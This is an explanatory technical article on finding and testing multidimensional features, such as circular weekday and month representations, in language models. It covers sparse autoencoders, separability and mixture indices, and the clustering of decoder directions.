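# Finding and Validating Multidimensional Features in Language Models by Clustering and Probing

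## Features, directions and subspaces in a language model

A multidimensional feature is a property of the text that a language model represents in a small subspace of two or more dimensions rather than along a single direction. The standard example is the day of the week. Several models represent the seven weekdays in calendar order around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, and a circle takes two dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reported circles for weekdays and months in OpenAI's early model GPT-2 and in the larger Mistral 7B. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a trained network into the variables it computes with and the procedures that act on them. If the variable is a position on a circle, a researcher who looks for seven separate weekday detectors will get the variable wrong,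 and probably the procedure too.

### Activations and their geometry

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. An activation is the residual stream vector for one token at one layer. In the smallest GPT-2, an activation is a list of 768 numbers, which can be pictured as a point, or as an arrow from the origin, in a space of d = 768 dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in this space, such as which weekday a token names.

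The 768 individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, because rotating the whole space and applying the reverse rotation to the weights that read from it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions and subspaces. A linear subspace is the set of points reached by adding up multiples of a few fixed vectors. One vector gives a line through the origin, and two give a plane. Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

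Suppose the weekdays form a perfect circle, with day k at the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7). Measured from the centre, Monday has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with Tuesday and Sunday, and of −0.90 with Thursday and Friday. If each day instead had its own unrelated direction, every pair would have a similarity near 0, and the geometry would not reflect the order of the days. If the days lay along a line from Monday at 1 to Sunday at 7, those two days would be the farthest apart, even though they are adjacent in the week.

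Principal component analysis (PCA) can be used to plot points that have 768 dimensions. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. A plot of the first two components preserves as much of the variation as any two-dimensional projection can, but it may miss the structure of interest. When Engels and colleagues applied PCA to their weekday, month and year points, the circle usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first tracked how strongly the feature was active.

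Unlike PCA, a linear probe uses labels. The researcher collects activations, labels each with its weekday, and fits weights w and an offset b so that w·x + b predicts the label from the activation x. A probe with two outputs can learn to predict the two coordinates of a point on a circle. If the probe succeeds on activations outside its training set, the information is present in a form that a linear function can read. Testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention.

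### Directions, sparse sums and superposition

Most work in the field starts from the linear representation hypothesis. In its usual form it makes two claims: each concept lies along a single direction in activation space, and an activation is a sparse sum of such directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote this down as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i and the number fᵢ gives its strength on the current token. The sum is sparse because most features are absent from most tokens, so that nearly all the fᵢ are zero.

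The idea that features are represented as directions goes back to word embeddings, tables with one vector per word, in which the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Elhage and colleagues also give a reason to expect such directions. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature in one step if that feature lies along a direction. A feature encoded in a more complicated way would take several layers to extract.

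A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. Superposition is the proposed solution, in which the model represents features along directions that are only almost orthogonal. The number of such directions, with cosine similarities below some small tolerance, can grow exponentially with d. These features interfere with each other, because one active feature looks like a slight activation of many others. If features are sparse, few are active together and the interference stays tolerable.

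Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network that had to represent five synthetic features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon. The five features had no cyclic order, and the pentagon came from the need to limit interference. The weekdays form a similar circle, but its order matches the calendar, which calls for a further explanation.

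### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sparse sums over a large and unknown set of directions, someone has to recover the set. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, set out a version that many later ones resemble. In slightly simplified notation, an encoder matrix E turns the activation x into a long list z of non-negative numbers, and a decoder matrix D turns z back into an approximation x̂:

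z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b and c are learned offsets. Each entry of z is a latent, which is silent on a token if its value there is zero. The column of D that belongs to a latent is its decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training minimises the average over all activations of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

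The left-hand term penalizes reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes active latents, and the constant λ sets the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and sparsity. Bricken and colleagues fix the decoder directions at length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking every z and lengthening the directions to match. Engels and colleagues write the penalty as a count of active latents, but a count has no useful gradient, so in practice training uses a smoother function.

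Bricken and colleagues trained such SAEs, with between 512 and 131,072 latents, on 8 billion activations from the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. Many latents had a clear meaning, such as one that was active on Arabic script. Papers often call the latents "features". This causes no problem when each feature has one direction, but an SAE may need several latents to reconstruct a feature that spans a plane. The decoder always reconstructs activations by adding up single directions, so a good reconstruction is not evidence that the model's own features are one-dimensional.

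### Circles before the weekdays

The idea of circular features came from much smaller networks trained on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by some m. On a clock face m is 12, and for days of the week it is 7, so two days after Saturday is Monday. Engels and colleagues trace the finding to Ziming Liu and colleagues (2022), who trained small models only on this task and found that the ones that generalised well had arranged the input numbers in circles. Neel Nanda and colleagues then worked out a "clock" algorithm by which such a network computes the answer from the circles, in effect by adding angles, and Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described a different one, the "pizza" algorithm. It remained open whether a model trained on ordinary text would also form circles.

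*GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* (Yedidia, 2023) reports a related shape in GPT-2. The model has a learned table with one 768-dimensional vector for each of the 1,024 positions a token can occupy in a prompt, and it adds the vector for a token's position to the token's own vector. Yedidia ran PCA on this table and found that three dimensions explained about 90% of the variance in the smallest GPT-2, and that the positions formed a helix within them. The helix was clear in eight of the nine GPT-2 models that Yedidia plotted and faint in the largest, GPT-2 XL. The vectors for the tokens themselves lay mostly outside the three dimensions, so position had something close to its own subspace. Yedidia had no explanation for why training should favour a helix. A token's position is also rather different from a concept such as Tuesday, which the model has to take from the text.

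Around the same time, SAE results were casting doubt on the view that feature directions are evenly spaced and unrelated. Bricken and colleagues saw that their latents' directions clustered by related meaning. They suggested that some features might be "feature manifolds", curves or surfaces in activation space with a continuum of values, and that some of these would have no unique description as a finite list of directions. This could explain feature splitting, in which larger SAEs divide one latent into several narrower ones. They offered these ideas as speculation and did not test them.

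### From directions to subspaces

Engels and colleagues turned the speculation into a hypothesis with a definite form. In the one-dimensional version, an activation is the sum of many sparse features, each a single number times its own direction. In theirs,

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

where fᵢ is now a short list of dᵢ numbers and Vᵢ is a matrix with d rows and dᵢ columns. The columns of Vᵢ span the subspace that belongs to feature i, and fᵢ says where in that subspace the current token falls. For the weekdays in GPT-2, V would have 768 rows and two columns, and f would be the point on the circle for the day in question. On a token to which the feature does not apply, f is zero. Ordinary directions survive as the case dᵢ = 1.

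Engels and colleagues require the subspaces to be nearly orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any unit vector in one subspace with any unit vector in another has an absolute value of at most a small number δ. They also require features to be irreducible, and statistically independent wherever they are active together. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together.

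They prove, by combining almost-orthogonal directions into groups, that the number of subspaces that fit can still grow exponentially with d, although the exponent they can guarantee shrinks with the square of the largest subspace's dimension. They infer that a model would use extra dimensions only for concepts that need them. The bound covers the worst case, in which every feature has the maximum dimension, so having a few circular features among many one-dimensional ones probably reduces the number that fit only slightly.

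### What "linear" means

The title of the 2024 preprint presented its circular features as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind *Toy Models of Superposition*, replied that July in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah conceded that the 2022 definition had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. The 2022 paper had promised an appendix on multidimensional features, but it never appeared. Olah considered mathematical linearity the more fundamental claim, because most interpretability work could adapt with little change if some features had several dimensions, but the field would have to start over if features were not mathematically linear.

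Linearity in this sense requires that features combine by addition and that a feature grows more intense by scaling. A circle in a plane can meet both conditions. Its plane contributes one term to the sum, like any other feature. When the intensity changes, each point on the circle moves along a ray from the origin, so the circle sweeps out a cone, and the day of the week depends only on the angle. In the final version of their paper, Engels and colleagues likewise suggest that a cone may best describe the structures they found.

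A feature can also be linear in the sense of being one-dimensional without meeting the condition on intensity. If a model encoded the weekday in the length of one arrow, short for Monday and long for Sunday, the code would be one-dimensional, but scaling the arrow would change the day, which breaks that condition.

The final version, which cites Olah's note, came out in 2025 as *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. The new title is more accurate because the weekday circle needs more than one dimension but still lies in a linear subspace, and a linear map can recover its coordinates.

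The correction also changes what older evidence supports. Many results in favour of the hypothesis come from linear probes, or from adding a vector to an activation and observing how the output changes. The Anthropic note classes both as evidence for mathematical linearity, but they provide little evidence about dimension, as the ideal weekday circle shows. Projecting all seven days onto the direction of Monday gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and negative values for the other four days. A threshold of 0.8 therefore picks out Monday without error. The same method works for every other day, so seven one-day probes can all be accurate even if the weekdays occupy only two dimensions.

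More recently, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis differently, into linear representation, in which the features are linearly embedded in the activations, and linear accessibility, in which a linear function can decode them. Olah had considered a similar readability condition and left it open. On the weekday circle, a linear function can recover the two coordinates, but computing the angle, and from it the number of the day, requires a nonlinear step.

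Olah's account makes it hard to count a feature's dimensions. Each ray of the cone has a fixed meaning, so it is itself a one-dimensional feature, and Olah thought it plausible that any multidimensional feature can be described as a collection of one-dimensional ones. A clean circle in the leading principal components doesn't settle the number of dimensions either. Neighbouring points on a curve are nearly parallel, and a model that has to distinguish them may bend the curve into further dimensions, which a researcher could easily dismiss as noise.

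A plot of a circle is only a starting point. Researchers first have to define what makes a feature irreducibly multidimensional. They can then find candidates by clustering the latents of a sparse autoencoder, which doesn't require labels, or by training probes, which does. After fitting a shape to the activations, they test the candidate by moving an activation to another point on the shape and checking whether the model's answer changes to match.

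## Deciding whether a feature needs more than one dimension

Any two unrelated features fill two dimensions when plotted against each other, so a two-dimensional plot doesn't prove that a model has a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues therefore give a statistical definition of when a feature breaks up into simpler ones, and call a feature irreducible if it does not. Each token on which the feature is active contributes one point f in a space of a few dimensions, and the points from all such tokens in a body of text form a cloud with a probability distribution p.

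### Separable features and mixtures

The definition allows the researcher to rotate and shift the cloud:

(a, b) = Rf + c

Here R is an orthonormal matrix, which rotates or reflects the cloud without stretching it, and c is a constant vector. The first few coordinates of the result form a, and the rest form b. The feature is reducible if some choice of R, c and the point where the coordinates split into a and b makes it separable or a mixture.

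A feature is separable if its components a and b are statistically independent, meaning p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Engels and colleagues suggest that the latitude and longitude of place names may be an example. A model might represent both whenever a place name appears, but they see no reason to treat the pair as a single feature if knowing one gives no information about the other. A Gaussian cloud (the bell curve in several dimensions) is always separable, because some rotation makes its coordinates independent.

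A feature is a mixture if its distribution has the form

p(a, b) = w·p₁(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)·p₂(a, b)

where w is greater than zero, the two parts do not overlap, and δ(b) puts all the probability at b = 0. In other words, a fraction w of the tokens lies flat in a space of fewer dimensions, and the other tokens lie elsewhere. Engels and colleagues suggest the language of the current token, if the model gives each language its own direction. French tokens then have a value on the French direction and zero on all the others. Since no token is French and German at once, a list of one-dimensional features that take turns describes the cloud completely. Their reasoning is that a concept that really needs a plane should spread over it, and that a concentration of points on a line inside the plane probably belongs to a simpler feature.

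A uniform circle passes both tests. One coordinate always narrows the other down to at most two values, so no rotation makes them independent. A straight line meets the circle in at most two points, which have zero probability, so the circle is not a mixture either. Seven points at the corners of a heptagon fail the second test because any two corners lie on a line, which makes the seven points a mixture with w = 2/7. Real activations are noisy and finite in number, and rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace the two conditions with two measures of how close a feature comes to satisfying them.

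### The separability index

The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b that any rotation can achieve:

S(f) = min I(a; b), with I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))]

Mutual information is zero when a and b are independent, and grows as one better predicts the other. A low index therefore means that the feature is close to separable. The shift c does not affect the index, because moving the cloud does not change how its coordinates depend on each other.

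A rotation in two dimensions is a single angle, and Engels and colleagues try 1,000 angles. They centre the cloud, scale it so that the root-mean-square distance from the centre is √2, clip it to a square six units wide and sort the points into a grid of 40 by 40 bins. They compute I from the bin counts at each angle and keep the lowest value. On synthetic clouds, they treat a lowest value of half a bit or more as a sign that the feature is probably not separable.

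Seven equally common points at the corners of a heptagon score well above that. At most angles, every corner has its own value of a and its own value of b, so either coordinate identifies the day and I is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. I is lowest when one axis, say the a-axis, passes through a corner. The other six corners then form three pairs with equal a, so a takes only four values and I falls to (1/7)log₂ 7 + (6/7)log₂ 3.5 = 1.95 bits.

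The index has no finite value for a continuous circle. One coordinate nearly determines the other, so I keeps rising as the bins get finer, and the index for any clean ring depends partly on the bin width. Small samples also inflate the index, because even independent coordinates look related when most of the 1,600 bins are empty.

The separable half of the definition has a forerunner in signal processing. Theis, in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, calls a random vector irreducible if it contains no independent component of lower dimension. Theis allows any invertible linear map in the search for such components, whereas Engels and colleagues allow only rotations and reflections. Suppose two independent features each take evenly spread values over the same range, and their directions meet at 60 degrees, so that together they fill a rhombus. An invertible linear map can separate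 the two features, but a rotation can't, so the separability index would wrongly count the rhombus as at least partly irreducible. Theis's algorithm avoids this problem by first rescaling the data so that its variance is the same in every direction, after which a rotation can separate the features.

Theis also proved that the split into irreducible parts is unique, apart from their order and invertible changes within each part, if the covariance is finite and the vector has no independent Gaussian component. Without uniqueness, two researchers could split the same cloud into different parts and both be right. Gaussian components are excluded because a round Gaussian cloud splits equally well along any pair of perpendicular axes. Gutch and Theis (2012) later gave a proof that needs only finite covariance in *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces*.

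An algorithm that assumes every part is one-dimensional can fail to recover how the parts were mixed. Theis mixed a two-dimensional irreducible source with a one-dimensional one and ran three standard algorithms that look for one-dimensional independent components. None recovered the original mixing in any of 100 runs, although two found the correct subspaces once their outputs were reordered.

### The ε-mixture index, worked by hand

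The ε-mixture index measures how much of a cloud fits into a narrow band:

M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²] )

The maximum is taken over all vectors v and numbers c. In two dimensions, v·f + c = 0 is a line, and if v has length one, |v·f + c| is the distance from the point f to that line. The band contains every point closer to the line than ε times the root-mean-square distance of all the points from it. The index is the largest fraction of points that such a band can contain, and a high value suggests a mixture.

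Engels and colleagues search for the best band by gradient descent. A point is either inside a band or outside it, which gives no gradient, so they replace the band's sharp edge with a smooth one and sharpen it over 10,000 steps. Every band gives a lower bound on the true maximum, so if the search gets stuck, the cloud will look less like a mixture than it is.

Simple shapes illustrate the scale at ε = 0.1, the value that Engels and colleagues use to rank clusters of SAE latents.

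Suppose first that exactly one of two features is active on each token, one along the horizontal axis and the other along the vertical axis. A band around either axis contains every point on that axis. At least one of the features accounts for at least half of the tokens, so the index is at least 0.5.

Now take a uniform circle of radius 1 and a vertical line at distance t from its centre. The root-mean-square distance of the circle's points from the line is √(½ + t²). A band through the centre, where t = 0, has a half-width of 0.1 × 0.707 = 0.071 and holds (2/π)arcsin(0.071), or about 4.5%, of the circle. A band near the edge does much better. It is wider, because the points are on average farther from its central line, and the circle runs almost parallel to it. The best band just touches the circle with its outer side, which requires

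t + 0.1√(½ + t²) = 1

The solution is t = 0.887, with a half-width of 0.113, so the inner side of the band lies at 0.773. The band contains the points within 39.4° of the rightmost point, an arc of 78.7° out of 360°, so the index is 0.22.

When seven equally common, tight clusters sit at the corners of a heptagon, a band along one side holds two of them. No band can hold three, because the narrowest strip that contains three corners is 0.38 wide and no band that reaches the circle is wider than 0.27. The index is therefore 2/7, or 0.29. With twelve clusters, as for the months, the best band holds three, so the index is 0.25.

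The index clearly separates the circle from two features that are never active together, but it hardly separates the circle from seven points. The strict definition classifies the exact circle and the seven exact points differently, while the softened measure gives them similar scores of 0.22 and 0.29. In their synthetic tests, Engels and colleagues judged a cloud with 18% of its points in the band unlikely to be a mixture and one with 26% likely to be one. If they used the same ε in those tests, an ideal weekday heptagon, at 0.29, would count as a probable mixture.

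A smaller ε would widen the gap. At ε = 0.01 the circle falls to 0.07, but the heptagon stays at 0.29 only if each cluster's spread is at most about 1% of the circle's radius. Real activations are unlikely to cluster that tightly.

A Gaussian cloud shows why the method needs both measures. The band that holds the most points runs through the middle and contains only 8% of them, so by the mixture index alone the cloud looks more irreducible than a circle. But its separability index is zero, so the method classifies it as reducible.

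Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not require a feature to be continuous. They say that points between the known values would further lower the mixture index and strengthen their impression of a single continuous quantity. In Anthropic's July 2024 note, Chris Olah put more weight on continuity when distinguishing a multidimensional feature from several one-dimensional features that occur together. He tentatively suggested that a model placing "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would be some evidence for a multidimensional feature. Whether the weekday ring meets that standard is still disputed.

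### Dependence on the data

Both indices describe a cloud of points that depends on the text as well as the model. Suppose Saturday and Sunday make up half of all day-of-the-week tokens. The band through those two corners then holds half of the points, which raises the mixture index from 0.29 to 0.5, the minimum for two features that are never active together. The index rises even though the model and its positions for the seven days are unchanged.

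The separability index has the same weakness. In text about places worldwide, latitude and longitude might be nearly independent. Japan's islands form an arc, so in text about Japan the two coordinates would depend on each other under any rotation. A researcher who used only text about Japan could conclude that the model has one irreducible location feature.

Dependence in the data doesn't prove that a model stores two variables together, either. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes small transformers trained on synthetic processes with known hidden parts. A model could represent all combinations of the parts in one joint space, whose dimension grows exponentially with the number of parts, or represent each part in its own orthogonal subspace, so that the total dimension grows linearly. For ten variables with three values each, a joint probability distribution takes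 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 numbers, while ten separate distributions take 20 in total.

Representing conditionally independent parts in separate subspaces loses no information, and the trained models did this. Early in training, the models also tended to use separate subspaces when noise or hidden dependencies made them less accurate. A model can thus put two dependent variables in different subspaces, but the separability index would count them as a single feature because they share mutual information.

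For features with more than two dimensions, Engels and colleagues approximate the full minimum and maximum by projecting each cloud onto pairs of neighbouring principal components (1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on) and averaging the scores. This approximation can miss a feature completely. For example, a feature might consist of equal clusters at four of the eight corners of a box with three unequal sides, with no two of those corners joined by an edge. The principal components run along the sides of the box, so projecting onto any two of them gives a rectangle with a cluster at each corner. Each projection is separable and has a separability index of zero, but the feature is not separable in three dimensions because the first two coordinates together determine the third.

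The measures can still be useful for ranking candidates. The weekday cluster in GPT-2 ranks ninth out of 1,000 when the two are combined. But there is no natural threshold at which a feature becomes irreducible, and Engels and colleagues concede that the degree of reducibility may be subjective.

### A definition based on interventions

A cloud can also score well on both measures even if the rest of the model doesn't use it. Engels and colleagues considered another definition that takes this use into account. It needs a set of prompts and a function h that summarises the model's output. For prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", h could return the weekday that the model scores highest.

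Let x and x′ be the activations at the same place in two of the prompts, and let M stand for the rest of the model, which turns an activation into an output. A projection matrix P picks out a subspace. It defines a representation space if, for every pair of prompts,

h(M((I − P)x + Px′)) = h(M(x′))

The left side replaces the part of x that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part of x′ and leaves the rest of x unchanged. If the model then gives the same answer as it does for x′, the subspace contains everything that matters for the answer. The test compares the model with itself, so it works even when the model's answers are wrong. The full activation space always passes, because replacing all of x with x′ is the same as running the other prompt. A representation space is minimal if no space of lower dimension passes. If a minimal space has more than one dimension, the representation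 is multidimensional.

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced in order around a unit circle, with Monday at (1, 0), and a researcher replaces only Monday's first coordinate with that of another day. Thursday and Friday both have the first coordinate −0.90, so using either one moves Monday to (−0.90, 0), halfway between them. The model cannot give both Thursday's and Friday's answers from the same point, so this line is not a representation space. Some other lines give each day a different value, but replacing one coordinate generally moves the point off the circle, and how the model responds to such a point has to be tested.

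Under this definition, a representation space is reducible if it divides into two orthogonal representation spaces, and running the rest of the model on each part separately and adding the outputs gives the same value of h as running it on both parts together. The test therefore depends on the model's computation, not on how often each weekday appears in ordinary text.

Engels and colleagues called this aspect of reducibility important but set the definition aside, because it needs a specific set of prompts and they wanted to discover features without choosing a task first. The choice of prompts also affects the answer. A plane may be enough if only the starting day varies, but the subspace must also encode the number of days to add if that varies too. The equation also has to hold for every pair of prompts, which is a strict requirement for a noisy model. In their main experiments, they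 first found candidates statistically and then intervened on them.

### Atomic features

A more recent definition excludes irreducible multidimensional features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) ask which set of directions describes all of a model's representations most compactly. They start from the linear representation hypothesis, which treats each representation as a sparse sum of directions, and require that the coefficients be nonnegative, with at most K nonzero for any input. Each direction has length one, and any linear combination of up to 2K directions must be at least a fixed fraction as long as its vector of coefficients. This condition prevents such combinations from canceling to zero and makes it possible to recover the coefficients from the representation.

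Peng and colleagues then prove that the set of directions is unique if every group of K directions occurs together in the inputs in a sufficiently varied way. No other exact description can use fewer directions per input. An exact description with fewer directions in total must sometimes use at least 2K for a single input. They call the directions in the unique set atoms. An atom is one-dimensional by definition, so a ring must come from several atoms that are active in an overlapping pattern.

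A feature's geometry can come from which latents are active together and how strongly, even if their decoder directions are unrelated. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with dates, using an embedding model from Google's Gemini family that turns a whole text into a list of 3,072 numbers. They fed it the 366 dates of a leap year and picked twelve month-related latents from an SAE with 131,072 latents. PCA on the values of those twelve latents alone, without their decoder directions, recovered the manifold of dates. They did the same for 374 colours with eight latents. They chose the latents and filtered the colours by inspection, so the examples show only that this can happen.

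The broader theory has more systematic support. It predicts that common atoms found by a small SAE will reappear in larger ones. In an SAE with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the decoder directions had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in each larger SAE trained on the same Gemini embeddings. The figure for a second embedding model was 69.4%. Both models represent whole texts, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next.

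The weekday ring would be a difficult case for the theory. A text can mention Monday and Thursday together, but a single weekday token names only one day, so the richness condition is doubtful for activations at that token. The condition on combinations also prevents the seven weekday atoms from sharing a plane if K is at least two, because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent. If K is at least four, the atoms must span seven dimensions.

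The atomic theory and the definition from Engels and colleagues can both fit the same PCA plot but differ on which features are basic. If the weekdays are seven atoms, the two-dimensional ring is only a projection of a larger structure, and the components that a researcher discards as noise should contain the rest of it.

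## Finding candidates by clustering decoder directions

The separability and mixture indices can only score a set of points that someone has already isolated. An activation on the token "Monday" also encodes the token's position, the topic of the text and much else, so a plot of raw activations mixes the weekday with this other information. Engels and colleagues isolate candidates without labels. They group the latents of a trained SAE that have similar decoder directions, then reconstruct the activations from one group at a time.

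### The search procedure

To repeat the search, a researcher needs an SAE trained on the residual stream at one layer and a large sample of activations from that layer. The steps are:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of decoder directions.
2. Group the directions into clusters so that similar directions end up together.
3. Pick one cluster and run the SAE on every activation in the sample. Set all latents outside the cluster to zero and rebuild the activation from the rest.
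4. Drop every token on which no latent in the cluster is active.
5. Apply PCA to the rebuilt points that remain.
6. Plot the leading components and look for a shape, or compute the two indices on them. Then go on to the next cluster.

The rebuilt point in step 3 is

r = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where the sum runs over the latents in the cluster, zᵢ is the value of latent i on the token and dᵢ is its decoder direction. If a "Monday" token activates one weekday latent at strength 5 and another at strength 1, r is five times the first direction plus the second, and the latents for position and topic drop out. A cluster of seven latents gives a cloud of at most seven dimensions, compared with 768 for the full activation. Tokens on which the whole cluster is silent all have r = 0. If the researcher kept them, this pile of identical points would swamp the plot and inflate the mixture index.

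The cloud shows the feature as the SAE reconstructs it. If the SAE doesn't reconstruct part of the weekday feature, or assigns part of it to a latent in another cluster, that part is absent from the plot.

### Why a sparsity penalty should produce similar directions

The procedure works only if the SAE gives a multidimensional feature several similar decoder directions. Engels and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty makes this likely. If only two directions span an irreducible plane, both latents have to be active on most tokens, since otherwise the feature would be a mixture. The penalty discourages this, so a large SAE should learn many directions in the plane and use only a few of them at a time. Because these directions are crowded into a plane, neighbouring ones have high cosine similarity. Researchers call this arrangement tiling, where many latents cover one feature and each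 is active on a small part of it.

The SAE can lower its penalty on the weekday heptagon by giving each day its own direction. Latents cannot be negative, so a simple way to cover the plane is with four directions, one for each end of two perpendicular axes. The latent values for a day at unit distance from the centre and at angle θ then add up to |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which averages 1.27 over the seven days. If each day has its own direction, the sum is exactly 1, so the penalty is 21% lower and the reconstruction is equally good. On a continuous circle, the average sum is 1.07 with seven evenly spaced directions and 1.006 with 24, so adding latents always lowers the penalty, but by less and less.

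Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of this result for a penalty on the sum of the latents' absolute values. Suppose two perpendicular directions already span the plane, and the loss is half the squared error plus λ times that sum. The penalty pulls each latent below its ideal value by λ, so a point with two large positive coordinates has a leftover error of (λ, λ). A third direction along the diagonal has a dot product of λ√2 with this error, while each unit of its activation adds only λ to the penalty. Activating the new latent slightly therefore reduces the error term by more than it increases the penalty, even though the original two directions could already reach every point. The same holds for every direction in the plane except the two axes.

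The proof assumes that the points are spread evenly over a circle of fixed radius, that λ is not too large, and that the latents take their best possible values. Dalili and Mahdavi note that it does not apply to SAEs that cap the number of active latents.

The number of latents an SAE uses to represent a circle can depend on whether the radius is fixed. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on synthetic shapes. On a circle of fixed radius, the loss kept falling as they added latents, up to dozens. When the points' distance from the origin varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, or four for a plane. Michaud and colleagues think these SAEs had probably learned the positive and negative directions of each axis. Such directions have cosine similarities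 of 0 and −1, so a search for similar directions would not group them.

Real weekday activations vary in intensity, so this result seems to undercut the argument for clustering. The argument may still hold if the weekday circle, unlike the synthetic one, is not centred on the origin. A latent activates only on one side of a flat boundary set by its encoder. If intensity varies by a factor of more than 1.6, no boundary within the plane of a centred heptagon can include Monday at every intensity and exclude the other six days. If the circle's plane instead misses the origin, changes in intensity sweep out a cone in three dimensions, and a boundary through the tip can separate Monday's ray from the other six at every intensity. An SAE could then tile the weekdays even though it would not tile a flat ring.

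Larger SAEs trained on GPT-2 divide the weekdays among separate latents. *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream* compares SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents. The smallest had a single weekday latent, which was strongly active on all seven days. The largest had ten weekday latents. Seven of these were active on one day each, and the other three were active on every day.

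### A test on two synthetic circles

Engels and colleagues first tried their method on data with a known answer, training SAEs on points from a single circle in two dimensions. With only two latents, the SAE had to use both on every point and used its learned offset to centre the reconstruction. With ten latents, the decoder directions spread out around the circle and only some latents were active on each point. The exact positions of the directions were arbitrary because a uniform circle has no preferred starting point.

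They then placed two circles in a ten-dimensional space, one in the plane of the first two coordinates and one in the plane of the next two. Each point was equally likely to come from either circle. They trained an SAE with 64 latents, and nearly every latent still in use had a decoder direction in one of the two planes. Clustering the directions into two groups separated the planes exactly, and rebuilding the points from each group recovered the two circles almost perfectly.

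This shows that the steps work together, but the test was easy. The planes were exactly perpendicular, the circles were never active on the same point, the radius was fixed, and Engels and colleagues told the clustering algorithm to find two groups. In a language model, many features are active at once and nobody knows how many clusters to look for.

### Two clustering methods and the choice of threshold

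Engels and colleagues used different clustering methods for their two models, mainly because of size.

| | GPT-2 (smallest version) | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 7 | 8 |
| Latents in the SAE | about 25,000 | 65,536 |
| Clustering method | spectral clustering | nearest-neighbour graph |
| Settings | 1,000 clusters | k = 2 neighbours, threshold 0.5 |
| Clusters found | 1,000 | about 2,700 |
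| Clusters inspected by eye | about 500 | about 2,000 |
| Circles found | weekdays, months, years of the 20th century | weekdays, months |

For GPT-2 they applied spectral clustering to an existing SAE published by Joseph Bloom. This method treats the latents as points in a network, with their similarities as the strengths of the links. It computes a few eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the network and groups the latents whose entries in those eigenvectors are close. The researcher must choose the number of clusters in advance, and the method assigns every latent to a cluster whether or not it belongs with the others. Here the clusters averaged about 25 latents each.

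Spectral clustering uses the similarities between all pairs of decoder directions, over 600 million for the GPT-2 SAE and 4.3 billion for the Mistral one. Engels and colleagues found it difficult to run on the Mistral SAE, so they built a simpler graph. They linked each decoder direction to its two nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, removed every link below 0.5, and treated each remaining connected set of latents as a cluster. The clusters ranged from two latents to 1,000.

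The cosine similarity threshold determines whether directions arranged in a circle form one cluster. If seven latents, one for each day of the week, have directions evenly spaced around a plane, adjacent directions are 51.4° apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.62. The similarity is −0.22 for directions two steps apart and −0.90 for those three steps apart. With a threshold of 0.5, each direction is linked to both neighbours, so all seven form one cluster even though Monday and Thursday point in nearly opposite directions. With a threshold of 0.7, no directions are linked, so the seven latents stay separate. A ring of eight or more evenly spaced directions would still form one cluster at 0.7 because neighbours are closer together, while a ring of five would not form a cluster even at 0.5.

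Engels and colleagues checked how sensitive the real weekday cluster was to these settings. For each pair of settings, they looked for the cluster that overlapped most with the original weekday cluster. At low thresholds, all latents merged into one cluster. At intermediate thresholds, the weekday cluster was identifiable, and at high thresholds, each latent was in its own cluster. They describe the intermediate range as reasonably stable. Changing the number of neighbours made little difference.

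The number of neighbours could matter more in a larger SAE. If an SAE had three nearly identical latents for each weekday, the two nearest neighbours of a Monday latent would be the other two Monday latents. The graph would then contain seven separate clusters of three, and no threshold could join them.

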